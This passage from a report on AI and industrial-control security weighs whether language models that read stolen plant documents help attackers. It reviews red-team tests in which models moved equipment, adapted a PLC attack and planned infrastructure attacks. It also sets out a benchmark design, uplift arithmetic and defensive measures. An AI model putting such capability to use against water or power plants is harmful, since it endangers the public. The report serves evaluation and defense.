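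The operators told the models where the network's boundaries were but gave them no engineering documents, so the test measured how much a model can learn from live equipment, which turned out to be quite a lot. One model recognized a protective relay as critical to safety. Another worked out the robotic arm's protection zones and limits of movement before moving it, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026).

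The models also got feedback on their mistakes, which a thief with only drawings would not. In one test, a model changed the wrong version of an operator screen, detected that the displays still looked the same, and then found the right version. Moving a robotic arm takes much less plant knowledge than predicting how a chemical process will respond to a change, so the eight successes shouldn't all count as demonstrations of process comprehension.

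The findings are preliminary. Booz Allen chose the environment and the objectives, and it hasn't named the two models it used. *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, rightly says that independent researchers would need to repeat the work to show how broadly the findings apply.

### One controller, and plans on paper

Other tests cover narrower tasks. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, September 1, 2026) describes a report that Claude could help hackers develop attack strategies against controllers used by water utilities and other industries. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* describes a test of this kind, in which researchers at the security company Forescout had Claude adapt a known attack from one controller model to another from the same manufacturer.

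The work took 8 hours and 32 minutes and cost $535.74 in usage fees. Claude spent much of the time on wrong hypotheses, and the researchers repeatedly had to redirect it. When they tried to take the attack further, they left the controller permanently unusable, according to TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT*. Forescout concluded that most attackers would probably prefer an easier method, though a government could easily afford $500.

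Claude had reference files in this test, but the task was to understand a product that many plants use, so a correct answer would have been the same wherever the controller was installed. Measuring uplift would also require knowing how long the same researchers would have needed without Claude, to compare with the 8 hours and 32 minutes.

Frenos, another security company, tested how well ten AI models could plan attacks. It gave each model information about a target, the access it already had, the actions available and a goal, then checked in a simulation whether each plan would have worked. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the study included 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 simulated runs. The three best models succeeded in 89.5 to 92.9 percent of their planning attempts. The other three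 leading commercial models succeeded in 17.9 to 31.9 percent, according to Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*.

These scores depend heavily on what Frenos told the models about the target. If it gave them a summary, someone had already done the synthesis and the models only had to plan from it. If it included raw drawings and program files, a plan could fail because the model misread them or because it planned badly. The models sometimes left out necessary steps or assumed access they didn't have. These look more like planning errors, but misreading the information could also cause them.

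A test of document reading should copy Frenos's distinction between "coverage", the share of attack paths on which a model succeeded at least once, and "consistency", the share of all its attempts that succeeded. An attacker who can easily try again may only need coverage. Someone interpreting stolen documents needs consistency much more, because ten different accounts of a plant, only one of them correct, don't help a reader who can't tell which one is correct.

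AI developers also run their own tests, but all such results become outdated quickly. Anthropic published research based on a critical-infrastructure simulation that used Claude Sonnet 4 in summer 2025. It has since noted that the model is no longer one of its most advanced.

### The CISS exercise

The closest thing to a test of learning how a plant works from supplied information was a contest between people, the Critical Infrastructure Security Showdown (CISS). The Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD) organizes the contest, in which teams attack small but real water and power systems under supervision. The schedule in SUTD's *Finals Briefing* (2025) set separate times for studying the systems and attacking them.

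The organizers promised the finalists a package by September 3, with recordings of network traffic and historian data from the different systems. They also promised to share open-source information and to send the list of objectives on September 9. Later that month, each team had three hours to explore the network without attacking anything. The final session lasted four hours, and the first hour was only on the power system.

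Each objective was worth up to 400 points, depending on its difficulty, and teams could earn more for stealth or novelty. Before each attack, a team had to tell the judge what it wanted to achieve and how, and then wait for approval.

In her briefing to the finalists, Marina Krotofil divided process comprehension into four parts: what the process produces and how, how the plant is built and wired, how it is controlled, and what its operating and safety limits are. She advised the teams to assume that any documentation was incomplete or not entirely accurate.

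Her four parts would make a good outline for an exam on a plant's documents, but the CISS score isn't a reliable measure of that understanding. A team could understand the water system perfectly and lose points because its software failed, or score well with little understanding by finding an easy way to switch something off. The promised package was also mostly traffic recordings and historian data, with few files of the kinds intruders have stolen, such as drawings and project files. The organizers told teams to do as they wished with the data, so some may have used AI, but the scoring wouldn't distinguish those teams from the rest.

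Small changes would make a similar exercise more informative. The organizers could give every team a written test about the plant after it had studied the package, and a second version of the test after the three-hour visit. The first score would show how much the team had learned from the files, and the improvement would show how much it gained from seeing the live system. If the organizers also gave AI to randomly chosen teams, they would have most of the missing experiment.

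### Choosing a plant and fixing the answers

A proper test needs a set of documents whose correct interpretation somebody already knows. There are three realistic sources.

| Source of documents | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Working testbed | Engineers can check an answer against the equipment | Small, tidy and often described in published papers |
| Simulated plant | Engineers can run it to see how it behaves, at almost any size | Someone has to invent the drawings and procedures, which will probably be too consistent |
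| Retired plant | Real scans, old revisions and handwritten changes | The equipment may be gone, and similar plants may still be running |

A retired plant is probably best for testing whether AI can link the same part across documents, because few people could convincingly fake decades of inconsistent names. A testbed or simulation is better for testing questions about how a plant behaves, since engineers can stop a pump and see what happens. Using both would cost more but would avoid many arguments about the results.

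Engineers who know the plant should write the answer key before anyone takes the test. Two of them should first answer each question separately, because a disagreement may reveal a wrong answer or a question with no definite answer. They can then settle the disagreement by inspecting the equipment or running the simulation. If they can do neither, they should remove the question or make "the documents don't settle this" the correct answer.

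The key should also record where in the documents each fact appears. Fu and Gabriel couldn't completely match the exact export of their turbine controller's logic to individual pages of the printout, so they could count the connections a model invented but not those it missed. A missed safeguard may be more serious than an invented pipe, so a test that counts only invented details would be a poor guide.

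Nobody could write an answer key for everything in a large plant, since the export for that one controller had 168,220 rows. The engineers would have to pick a sample of facts, and should do so before seeing which ones the models get right. They should include some dull facts, such as which pump is the spare, because experts tend to ask about the interesting equipment.

### Questions for each ability

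Extraction, linking and inference need separate scores, since a single average could hide complete failure at one of them. Suitable questions could be quite ordinary:

- **Extraction:** What is the normal operating pressure of this vessel?
- **Linking:** Which name in the historian belongs to this level sensor on the P&ID?
- **Inference:** If this pump stops for maintenance, which tank levels will change, and in which direction?

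Errors in extraction would carry over into the other answers, so the researchers should run the linking and inference questions twice, once with the facts the model extracted and once with the correct facts. If the correct facts raise the score a lot, extraction was the main problem, and if the score barely changes, the problem is in linking or inference.

Inference questions need the most care, because a model can answer many of them from textbook knowledge. The useful questions are about places where the plant departs from normal practice, so that a model has to use the documents to correct what general knowledge would suggest. The sensor that bypassed the main controller in Green and colleagues' water system would be an ideal subject. A test made up entirely of such oddities would underrate the model, so it should also include ordinary arrangements, in roughly the proportion that engineers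 find them.

### Missing pages and conflicting drawings

Thieves may not get every document, so the researchers should test several versions of the set. One might be complete, one might lack a random third of the documents, and one might lack an entire type, such as the controller programs. The drop in score between versions would be one of the most useful results, because it would show which documents matter most for understanding the plant.

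Contradictions are harder to produce well. The easy method is to alter a correct drawing, for example by moving a valve, but models may be much better at finding planted errors than real ones. In a Booz Allen study of software flaws, the models tested scored near the maximum on a planted flaw, while all nine leading models scored zero on a genuine one in a large production library, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. That result may not carry over to plant drawings, but it would be safer to use real conflicts between successive revisions wherever they exist.

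The scoring should give credit for noticing a gap in the documents. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns nothing, guessing can raise the score but never lower it, so the test rewards guesses that a careful engineer wouldn't make. Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses *k* points and "I can't tell" scores zero. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of one point, answering is better than saying "I can't tell" when the chance of being right is above 50 percent. With a penalty of four points, the threshold is 80 percent.

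If the documents don't contain the answer, "I can't tell" should earn the full point, preferably only if the person or model also identifies what is missing. Most questions still need to be answerable from the documents, because otherwise a model that declined every question would get an excellent score.

This ability exists, at least in software built for it. Fu and Gabriel's assistant stops if it can't find the name an engineer has entered, declines requests it doesn't support, and records when its limits have cut a search short. This behavior comes largely from fixed software around the language model, so a test would have to specify the whole system, not just name the model. The token budget matters too. A tenfold difference in it produced the gap between 0.1 and 1.4 steps on Cooling Tower, and AISI found no sign of performance levelling off as budgets increased.

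### People with and without AI

Uplift is how much better people do with AI than without it, so testing AI alone can't measure it. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran a human uplift study of general cyberattacks for the research organization RAND. They recommend that regulators require AI developers to report on the uplift their models might provide. A test with plant documents would need five groups: novices with and without AI, engineers with and without AI, and AI alone.

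| Comparison | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Novices with AI against novices without | Whether beginners can understand a plant that would otherwise defeat them |
| Engineers with AI against engineers without | How much time AI saves people who can already read the documents |
| Novices with AI against engineers without | Whether AI can replace engineering training for this task |
| AI alone against novices with AI | Whether a beginner improves the answers or makes them worse |
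| AI alone against engineers with AI | How much an expert's checking is worth |

The engineers should have relevant experience but no knowledge of this plant. Within each level of experience, the researchers should randomly choose who gets AI, because people who volunteer to use it may already be better with computers. Everyone should have the same time limit and ordinary tools, including a web browser and whatever software opens the files. An intruder without AI would still have these tools, so a comparison group without them would make AI look more useful than it is.

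It is getting difficult to keep AI out of that comparison group, because search engines answer questions with AI and people who use a chatbot every day at work will be tempted to open one. The researchers would need to control the participants' computers. If they wanted each person to work both with and without AI, they would also need a second plant, because participants would remember what they had learned about the first.

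The AI-alone arm is the cheapest, so it will probably be the one most researchers run. Its results can overstate or understate how much AI helps people. A model might score 90 percent by itself but help novices very little if they ask it the wrong questions. Another might score badly by itself but save engineers days of searching through files.

### Answers the model already knows

Some of the most convenient test material is also the most widely published. Krotofil's slides for CISS refer the teams to a research paper describing SWaT, the water treatment testbed used in the exercise, and to another on attacks against it. Any large language model may have been trained on both, so one that correctly described SWaT's tanks might be repeating the paper rather than interpreting the documents it was given. The same problem applies to the Tennessee Eastman process.

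P&IDs from real plants are often confidential, so models may have seen few of them in training, as Alimin and Schweidtmann point out. A high score on a famous testbed could therefore greatly overstate how well the model would do with documents from an unfamiliar waterworks.

The simplest check is to ask all the questions without supplying any documents. If a model gets 40 percent right without them, those answers came from memory, general knowledge or lucky guesses, and only the improvement above 40 percent is evidence that it used the documents. The human participants should answer the same questions, or at least a sample of them, without documents, because engineers also know what a typical plant looks like.

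Researchers can also rename the equipment and change some of the layout, so that facts the AI memorized in training become wrong. The engineers then have to recheck the whole set, since moving one pipe may mean a procedure or an interlock no longer makes sense. New, unpublished documents are better if researchers can get them, but they will not stay new indefinitely. Sending them to a commercial AI service may put them on the provider's servers, so researchers should first get the provider to agree not to keep them or train on them.

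### Grading, and telling refusal from failure

Graders shouldn't know whether an answer came from a novice, an engineer or a model. Removing the names isn't enough, because AI prose is often recognizable and its fluency may impress or irritate a grader. Having everyone fill in the same form is better, with a component's name in one box and a short reason in another. A computer can grade most of the form against the answer key, leaving only the reasons for people. Two people should grade each reason independently, and the researchers should publish how often the two graders disagreed.

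A low score may also mean that the model refused the task. The Next Web describes a case in which one model declined a task because it had no login credentials, while a version of the same model tuned for cybersecurity carried it out. Booz Allen concluded that the effect of a model's safeguards changes with context and configuration. Its *Cyber Weapon Index* puts an asterisk beside models that refused to execute attacks without special authorization, which helps readers distinguish refusal from inability.

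In Frenos' tests, three leading commercial models did very well and three did badly, but the success rates alone don't show whether the second group was less capable or more likely to refuse. The best commercial models scored far higher than open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yeni Şafak relates this gap to differences in safeguards, but stronger safeguards would normally lower a model's score.

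For each question, the researchers should record whether the model's response was right, wrong, a statement that the documents don't settle the question, or a refusal. They could then report one score for the model as the public can use it, counting refusals as failures, and another for its underlying ability. To estimate the second score, it would be better to test a version without the usual safeguards, which developers sometimes give to trusted evaluators, than to drop the refused questions. Dropping them could inflate the score, because the model may refuse the hardest or most sensitive ones.

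Models will probably refuse less often in these tests than in tests of hacking, so a developer can't rely on refusals to limit this use of its models. That makes it more important to measure how well the models can do the work.

### Handling sensitive questions

Researchers can learn most of what they want to know about comprehension by asking maintenance questions, without having anyone design an attack. Someone who can predict what happens when a pump is out of service, and find every instrument that would show it, understands that part of the plant.

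A few categories of question would still be sensitive even if they didn't mention an attack, including questions about the limits beyond which equipment fails, the points where several safeguards depend on the same part, and changes that staff would be slow to notice. These questions matter for the test because AI may be worst at understanding safeguards. Only a small group of vetted engineers should see them, on computers with no outside connection, and the published report should give a score for each category without the questions or answers.

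The documents need protection too, including those of a retired plant if the owner built others to the same design. Some owners won't allow the files to leave the site. The researchers might then have to run an open-weight model on a local machine. The best open-weight model reached only 36.2 percent in Frenos' planning test, compared with 92.9 percent for the best commercial model. A test under those conditions could easily understate what a thief could do, because a thief could ignore the owner's rules and use a commercial model online.

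### Uplift as a ratio of times

A convenient measure of uplift is how many times faster people reach a set score with AI than without it. **All the numbers in this example are invented.** Suppose the set score is 80 percent, the time limit is 60 hours, and each group has five novices.

Four of the five novices without AI take 25, 33, 40 and 52 hours, and the fifth never reaches 80 percent. The novices with AI take 6, 8, 10, 15 and 31 hours. The median, or middle value, is 40 hours without AI and 10 hours with it. An average can't be calculated for the group without AI because one person has no finishing time, and in the other group the slowest person would pull the average up to 14 hours.

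| Group (invented numbers) | Median without AI | Median with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 40 hours | 10 hours | 40 ÷ 10 = 4 |
| Engineers | 12 hours | 8 hours | 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5 |

AI makes the novices four times as fast and the engineers one and a half times as fast. The novices with AI also finish sooner than the engineers without it, which would be more worrying than either speedup because far more people could then do the job.

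If three of the five unaided novices had failed to reach 80 percent, we would know only that their median time was more than 60 hours. The uplift would then have to be reported as "more than 6", not exactly 6. If most of the novices with AI had also failed, there would be no ratio to report.

The measured uplift also depends heavily on the set score. AI might get everyone to 80 percent quickly but leave them stuck there because the remaining questions depend on missing or contradictory documents. The same people might show no uplift at a set score of 95 percent. Researchers should therefore choose the score before the test and also publish results for a few others, so that they can't pick whichever ratio makes the better headline. With five people in a group, one unusually slow or fast person could also shift the median a lot, so a real study would need many more people.

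### Getting twenty facts right at once

In another invented example, someone needs 20 facts about a plant to all be right, and a model gets each one right 95 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. At 99 percent accuracy, it is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent.

| Accuracy for each fact | Expected wrong facts out of 20 | Chance that all 20 are right, if errors are independent |
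|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.5% | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising accuracy from 95 to 99 percent more than doubles the chance of a completely correct set. An engineer could get the same improvement without a better model by correcting four out of every five of the model's errors, which would cut the error rate from 5 percent to 1 percent.

The errors probably wouldn't be independent. A model that misreads one drawing may get six facts wrong together and everything else right. At 95 percent accuracy, the chance of getting every fact in a set right could in theory be as high as 95 percent, if all the errors always occurred together, or as low as zero, if the model always got exactly one fact wrong. At 99 percent accuracy, the range is 80 to 99 percent. A test should therefore report how often a model gets a whole related set of facts right, since nobody can reliably calculate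 that from its average accuracy.

The calculation is most relevant to somebody who needs an exact effect and has only one chance to get it.

### Why a high score wouldn't show the ability to cause damage

Even a perfect score would only show that someone had understood the documents, which may no longer match the plant. Some relevant knowledge is also missing from most plant documents. Krotofil's CISS briefing covers two timing properties that affect how hard a process is to control. Dead time is the delay between a controller's output and its first visible effect. The time constant is how long the process then takes to complete 63.2 percent of its total change. Engineers may have recorded these values or be able to estimate them from historian data, but a P&ID doesn't normally include them.

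An attacker who understands a plant still needs access to the right machines and software that works on them, and Triton's developers failed to produce such software. The equipment may also not respond as intended. In Booz Allen's laboratory, one controller at first rejected a command to stop, and in one run a local setting kept a model from starting a motor remotely. A working plant would also have mechanical protection and staff who could close a valve by hand.

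A comprehension test leaves all of this out because including it would make the score as hard to interpret as the CISS score. Reporting the result as a measure of attack capability would be a mistake. Even if AI could answer every question about a plant's drawings, it would be reasonable to conclude only that one part of an attacker's preparation had become easier, at least for plants whose files are about as good as those in the test.

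A low score wouldn't show that plants are safe from AI either, because the models in Booz Allen's laboratory found and moved a robotic arm without reading any drawings of it.

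## How much faster reading would shorten an attack

A test like the one just described would measure how much faster people can understand a plant's documents with AI, but not how much sooner they could attack the plant. The time saved on an attack depends mostly on what share of the total work was reading before they used AI.

### The share of the work that reading takes

Suppose document synthesis takes a share *f* of the total effort, and AI makes it *s* times faster. If the original effort is 1, the other steps still take 1 − *f*, and synthesis now takes *f*/*s*. The whole attack therefore becomes

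1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains when they speed up one part of it.

The values of *f* and *s* in this section are illustrative, not measured. If an attack needs 12 months of work, synthesis is 25 percent of that work (*f*), and synthesis becomes 10 times faster (*s*), then synthesis shrinks from 3 months to about nine days. The total falls to 9.3 months, making the attack about 1.29 times faster. Even instant synthesis would leave 9 months of other work, so the overall speedup can't exceed 1.33 times. If synthesis is 60 percent of the work, the same tenfold speedup cuts the total to about 5.5 months, making the attack about 2.2 times faster.

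| Share of effort spent on synthesis (*f*) | Synthesis 2 times faster | Synthesis 10 times faster | Instant synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 25% | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

When *f* is low, further increases in the AI's reading speed hardly shorten the attack. With *f* at 25 percent, making reading 100 times faster instead of 10 times faster only raises the overall speedup from 1.29 to 1.33. Faster reading can't halve the total time unless reading takes up at least half of it. A rough estimate of *f* would therefore be more useful than a precise measurement of *s*.

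None of the incident reports, experiments and capability tests described so far measures *f*. Green and colleagues come closest, judging that relating data points to equipment is among the most time-consuming tasks in process comprehension. But that task could still take up only a small part of the time needed for an attack.

The share must also vary so much between industrial attacks that a single average wouldn't mean much. It is close to zero for an attacker who finds an exposed operator screen and changes whatever he can, but could be well over half for one who already has access and wants a precise, hidden effect on an unusual process.

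### Overlapping steps, faster tools and repeated work

The formula assumes that attackers do one step at a time. According to Krotofil, they can gather information before they choose a target, while they are breaking in, or afterward. She also reports that the Triton team took 12 months to reach the machines it needed. Suppose, for illustration, that some of its members had spent three of those months reading documents they already had. Instant reading would have saved them three months of work, but the attack wouldn't have come sooner because the team would still have needed 12 months to reach the machines.

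A second assumption is that AI speeds up only the reading. If it also makes the other steps *r* times faster, the new total is (1 − *f*)/*r* + *f*/*s*. With *f* at 25 percent, doubling the speed of everything except the reading makes the attack 1.6 times faster, compared with 1.29 times for reading ten times faster. Doing both makes the attack 2.5 times faster.

Speeding up the other steps also makes reading a larger share of the total time. In this example, halving the time they take raises reading's share from 25 to 40 percent. If AI helps much more with programming than with old drawings, synthesis could become the bottleneck even if it isn't one now.

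Some evidence suggests that AI speeds up the other steps. Dragos estimated that AI cut the time needed to write tools for the intrusion at the Monterrey water utility from days or weeks to hours. Jimmy Wylie, a malware analyst at Dragos, tried something closer to an industrial attack at S4x26, a 2026 conference on industrial security. He used AI to help him recreate FrostyGoop, malware that had disrupted heating in the Ukrainian city of Lviv in 2024. IIoT World reports that AI made the work faster, but that producing working, destructive malware still took specialized engineering knowledge, custom testbeds and an understanding of the physical target.

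IIoT World concludes that AI "does not lower the expertise barrier", while Dragos wrote of the Monterrey attack that attackers need less and less knowledge of industrial systems. Both can be true because they concern different steps. Claude could show the Monterrey attacker which server mattered, which is much easier than building malware that works on a heating controller.

Errors reduce the time saved. In the 12-month example, suppose that the AI misreads a drawing and the attacker only finds out later, when he has to repeat a third of the other work. That adds 3 months to the 9.3, so the attack takes 12.3 months, slightly longer than without AI. If this happened in half of all attempts, the average would be 10.8 months, and the gain would fall from 1.29 times to 1.11. This slightly overstates the effect of AI errors, since people misread drawings too. An attacker could avoid some of these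 errors by checking the AI's answers, but the checking counts as reading time and lowers *s*.

An average that includes repeated attempts is the wrong measure for an attacker who has only one chance, since a mistake might alert the staff and end the operation.

### People who couldn't have done it at all

The formula compares two finishing times, so it doesn't apply to attackers who would never have finished without AI. Katell Thielemann, an analyst at the research company Gartner, worries about them. She says in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* that AI can take in technical drawings and process manuals from public sources, so politically motivated hackers "or anyone determined enough" can learn how control loops work. Small Wars Journal's *AI and the Hydra Effect* (2025), an article about outdated industrial equipment, extends the concern to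 terrorist and criminal networks.

For beginners, the chance of getting through each step matters more than the time it takes. Suppose a group has a 10 percent chance of making sense of a plant's documents and, if it does, a 20 percent chance of completing the rest of the attack. Its overall chance is 2 percent. If AI raises the first figure to 80 percent, the overall chance becomes 16 percent, eight times as high, even if the reading would have taken the group at most a few days without AI. So a small *f* doesn't mean that AI reading is harmless when beginners use it.

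However, the same multiplication limits the danger, because a group with a 1 percent chance of managing everything else would only go from a 0.1 percent chance of success to 0.8 percent. People who can't read a P&ID usually can't test an attack on industrial equipment either. Many also don't need documents, because they are content to make a tank overflow or a freezer warm up.

Krotofil (2026), in the conference abstract *Tracing Adversary Steps*, predicts that AI will streamline the design of precise physical attacks by automating "previously manual or highly laborious tasks" and partly replacing specialists. The abstract also describes an attack on a system that tracks the location of people and equipment, with "numerous nontrivial hurdles" between finding a flaw in the system and fooling its operators. Some of these hurdles involve mathematics and geometry. AI might well help with those,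 but not by reading the victim's files.

### Many plants at once, and old archives

The calculation so far concerns an attack on one plant that the attacker has already chosen. Faster reading could matter more while the attacker is still choosing a target. Green and colleagues argued that an attacker would have to build process comprehension separately for each facility, and this effort now discourages anyone from studying many plants.

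Suppose an expert needs two weeks to get a basic understanding of one plant from its files. Studying 100 plants would take him nearly four years, so he would never try. If AI made the reading ten times faster, studying all 100 would take 20 weeks. He could then compare them and pick the one that best suited his purpose or needed the least work in the later steps. The formula can't capture this benefit, because it treats the effort outside reading as fixed.

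Palo Alto Networks makes a similar point, arguing that the most advanced models let attackers "evaluate more targets" as well as speed up a single attack. The company sells security products and its claim isn't specific to plant documents, but the reasoning is sound.

Screening also tolerates errors much better than planning does. Suppose 5 of the 100 plants are suitable, and the AI picks 4 of them along with 10 unsuitable ones. More than two-thirds of its picks are wrong, but the expert has only 14 plants to check instead of 100. A model with the same error rate would be nearly useless for working out how one plant's safeguards work together.

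One past attack may have involved this kind of selection, though without AI. In December 2016, malware known as Industroyer or CRASHOVERRIDE cut power in part of Kyiv. Nobody outside the operation knows how the attackers chose the substation, but Krotofil suggests they may have picked it because a contractor had published a detailed network diagram and an operator screen on its website. If so, the documents helped them choose a target but didn't enable them to do much to it. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that the attack caused no lasting damage.

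If AI makes reading cheap, old thefts could also become more dangerous. Intruders have been taking plant documents since at least 2007, and probably no one has read everything they took. A folder that wasn't worth an engineer's time in 2012 might now be worth the few dollars it would take to have an AI read it. Its original owner couldn't do anything about this, and might not know that the stolen copy exists.

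Contractors' archives are especially valuable because one firm may hold the designs of many plants. Other files are even easier to obtain because some people upload them to VirusTotal, a public service that checks files for malware, without realizing that others can download them. Krotofil describes two studies of the service. In one, the security company FireEye found a large number of highly sensitive engineering, contract and purchasing documents in 2018. In the other, the company Otorio found thousands of project files.

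Otorio's researchers wrote software to analyze the project files automatically, and GE Vernova could turn its own controller data into a graph without a language model. Conventional software could therefore already read some kinds of document in bulk. AI probably adds more for scanned drawings and written procedures, which conventional software handles badly.

The main weakness of the archive argument is that the files go out of date. If 3 percent of a plant's relevant details changed each year, about a quarter would be wrong after ten years, and faster reading wouldn't show which ones. Large vessels and pipes may stay in place for decades, but set points and passwords can change in an afternoon. An old archive might therefore still help an attacker choose a plant, but it would be risky to rely on for precise planning.

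The need for access is the other weakness. An attacker who understands 100 plants but can get into only two still has just those two to choose from. Krotofil concludes from the Triton case that operations like it do "not scale easily", and the attackers spent the year she cites gaining access. However, the contractors that hold the drawings may also have trusted connections to their clients, so one intrusion could give an attacker both the drawings and access to the plants.

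### What even perfect reading would leave undone

Some information is available only from the running plant. Drawings show where sensors are, for example, but not when their readings will rise and fall together. In her thesis, Krotofil looked for groups of sensors whose readings do this, so that defenders could spot a falsified reading. In one group of four sensors in the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant, all the readings moved together during one disturbance, but one stopped matching the rest during another.

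Finding the right sensor groups took the most time in that work, and it went best with human help. She expected this to be onerous in a real facility with hundreds or thousands of sensors. Her work was defensive, but an attacker who wants a plant's readings to look normal has to understand the same relationships between sensors. AI could help analyze the measurements, but getting them requires access to the live plant or a long, recent set of historian data.

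Physical effects can also defeat a plan based on excellent information. In *Evil Bubbles*, Krotofil (2017) describes a failed scenario from her research on causing lasting economic damage. Suppressing the alarms electronically wasn't enough, because the disturbance kept spreading through the plant. It set off more alarms in equipment further along, and a safety shutdown followed. She was apparently working with a simulation, as she did in her thesis, so she would have known far more about the process than most thieves could learn from its documents.

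Protective equipment works whether or not an attacker has read about it. He might learn from a P&ID that a relief valve exists, but he would still have to deal with it. Krotofil thinks a crude attempt to destroy a process by overheating a tank would probably only trigger the emergency shutdown and the relief valves.

Staff can also keep a plant running after a successful intrusion. In March 2026, ransomware hit the SCADA system of the water treatment plant in Minot, North Dakota. According to Kaspersky ICS CERT, operators worked manually for about 16 hours until a replacement server was ready, and city officials said the water system stayed operational and safe throughout. The attackers may not have been trying to affect the water, but attackers who were would have faced the same operators. An attacker can learn from written procedures what staff are supposed to do in an emergency, but not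 how quickly the people on that shift will notice a problem or what they will improvise.

AI might reduce some of these difficulties, for example by helping to build a simulation of the plant. But a simulation based on stolen files would reproduce any errors in those files, and the attacker would need live measurements to find them.

### Is reading what holds attackers back?

People who study industrial attacks disagree about what the bottleneck is, partly because they have different attackers in mind.

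The best argument that synthesis is the hard part comes from Green and colleagues. In their water-tank experiment, they placed the attacker between two devices that were exchanging data. This technique was already well understood, and tools for it were freely available. It was harder to work out what the data meant and what the operators would see. Help Net Security argues more broadly that wanting to destroy a plant is common, but knowing how takes years of experience in an industry, which attackers generally lack.

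Green's team deliberately didn't study how attackers gain access, though, so their experiment can't show that understanding a system takes longer than getting in. Reading wasn't enough even for the part they did study, since they developed one component by experimenting with the device and the manufacturer's own software. Much of the know-how Help Net Security refers to is also general engineering knowledge, which doesn't depend on stolen documents.

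Others think the bottleneck is access or testing. Triton supports both views, because its developers spent a year getting in and their software then failed, which more testing might have prevented. That year is the best evidence for access, along with Kaspersky ICS CERT's finding that the worst-hit organizations had neglected the security of their automation, which it attributes mainly to a lack of money. Wylie's experience with FrostyGoop also supports testing, since he still needed testbeds even with AI's help.

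But access is often easy. Help Net Security reports that the security company Cato Networks counted 14,426 internet addresses in 70 countries that received automated requests to read data over a common industrial protocol between September and November 2025. Some of those addresses may not have belonged to real controllers, but many people are evidently looking for them. Evgeny Goncharov, the head of Kaspersky ICS CERT, says in Security MEA's *Kaspersky Reports Rise in Cyberattacks on Manufacturing Sector* that attackers are realizing that targeting a factory's industrial systems "is not rocket science". He was talking about factory shutdowns, which are much easier to cause than precise damage and may not require much testing either.

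Almost all the requests Cato saw were only for data, and the attempts to change anything came from a single machine. This fits a third view, that attackers could do more damage than they choose to. On this view, states already have most of what they need and are waiting for a reason to use it. SANS, the security training organization, warns that when intruders quietly study a plant while production continues, disruption becomes "a question of timing rather than capability". An article on longform.social reports that Dragos considers one group's theft of alarm data, project files and process information highly likely to be preparation for offensive operations in a geopolitical conflict.

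The argument that attackers are holding back is plausible for states, which have to consider retaliation, but weak for many other attackers, who clearly want to do harm and can't. Wylie, in *ZionSiphon*, says that the malware aimed at Israeli water plants was intended to do harm but couldn't affect industrial equipment, so Dragos doesn't consider it a credible threat. Even for states, the argument assumes that the capability exists. Keeping access to a network for years shows patience, but it doesn't show that the intruders could cause a particular physical effect on command. Cato's figures don't show whether attackers are holding back, because someone who sends only read requests may lack the will to interfere, the knowledge, or both.

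Even if intent is what limits attacks, faster reading could matter a great deal once that intent changes. Suppose the 12 months of work consist of 6 months gaining access, 3 months reading, and 3 months building and testing. Reading is a quarter of the total, but half of what remains for an intruder who is already inside when the order comes. Reading ten times faster would cut those remaining 6 months to 3.3, a speedup of about 1.8 times, compared with 1.29 times for the full 12 months. A group that had kept its access without studying the plant would gain the most. Volt Typhoon kept access to some networks for at least five years, so it may have had plenty of time to read the documents without AI.

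## Protecting engineering documents, and limiting their value once stolen

Plant owners can make engineering documents harder to steal, and they can set up their plants so that stolen documents are less useful to a thief. Government agencies recommend many of the measures below, but the two main sources, a British-led guide and an FBI advisory, don't give figures for how much any measure reduces theft or damage. The advice rests on the judgment of people who investigate intrusions, though a few measures have firmer support.

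| Measure | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Decoy documents | One pipeline company's trial |
| Giving contractors printouts instead of original data | One test of AI on a long printout |
| Manual operation | Real incidents, one with a recorded duration |
| Mechanical and built-in protection | Real incidents and expert judgment |
| Restricted access, stronger logins, contract terms | Expert judgment |
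| Separated networks, locked controllers | Expert judgment |
| Watching for bulk copying, care with photographs and tenders | Reasoning from how known thefts happened |

### Where the files are and who can open them

An owner first has to know what documents exist. The British National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote a guide to this with agencies from the United States and five other countries, which CISA (2025) announced on September 29, 2025. *Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture* recommends listing all the OT information a company holds or shares, with each item's purpose, format, access permissions and retention period. Making the list would probably turn up old copies on shared drives, and deleting any that nobody needs takes almost no effort.

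Where OT systems lack adequate security controls, the NCSC considers it acceptable to keep drawings on the office network instead, with extra oversight of what leaves the plant's systems. Dragonfly and others took their files from office networks, but a restricted store that requires a second proof of identity is much harder to steal from than an ordinary file server that anyone with a stolen password can browse.

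The guide recommends that second proof for high-value information, and "least privilege", meaning people can open only what their job requires. Least privilege becomes a problem when a technician working at three in the morning needs a wiring diagram he has never used before. It would be better to let him open it and notify a supervisor than to refuse him. If the document store is too awkward to use, staff will keep private copies on their laptops.

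The NCSC suggests deciding what to protect most by imagining an attack and asking which information the attacker would need. Safety studies would rank near the top. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers go through a process systematically and write down what could go wrong and what would follow. An attacker who stole a good one could skip much of this analysis.

### Copies outside the company

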